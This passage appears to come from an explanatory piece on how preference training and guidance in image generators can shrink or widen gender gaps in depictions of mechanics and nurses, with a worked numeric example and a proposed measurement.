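Suppose a generator draws women in 20% of its pictures of mechanics and 90% of its pictures of nurses. If raters prefer pictures of women, and training on their ratings doubles the odds of drawing a woman in both jobs, the shares become 33% and 95%, and the gap between the jobs shrinks from 70 percentage points to 61. If raters instead prefer typical pictures, training makes those pictures more common, and the male majority among mechanics and the female majority among nurses can both grow.

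A reward for matching the prompt would bring back the comparison with a reference group. If the reward rises with the logarithm of the probability that a picture shows a mechanic, the trained distribution has the same form as the one guidance is meant to produce. At a suitable strength, training alone would have the effect of a guidance scale of 2, and turning guidance off would not remove that effect.

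These are predictions from the formula. The comparisons above between base and post-trained models all involve language models, so they don't show how large the effect is in images. Measuring it would require comparing the same image generator before and after preference training, using the same prompts, with guidance both on and off.
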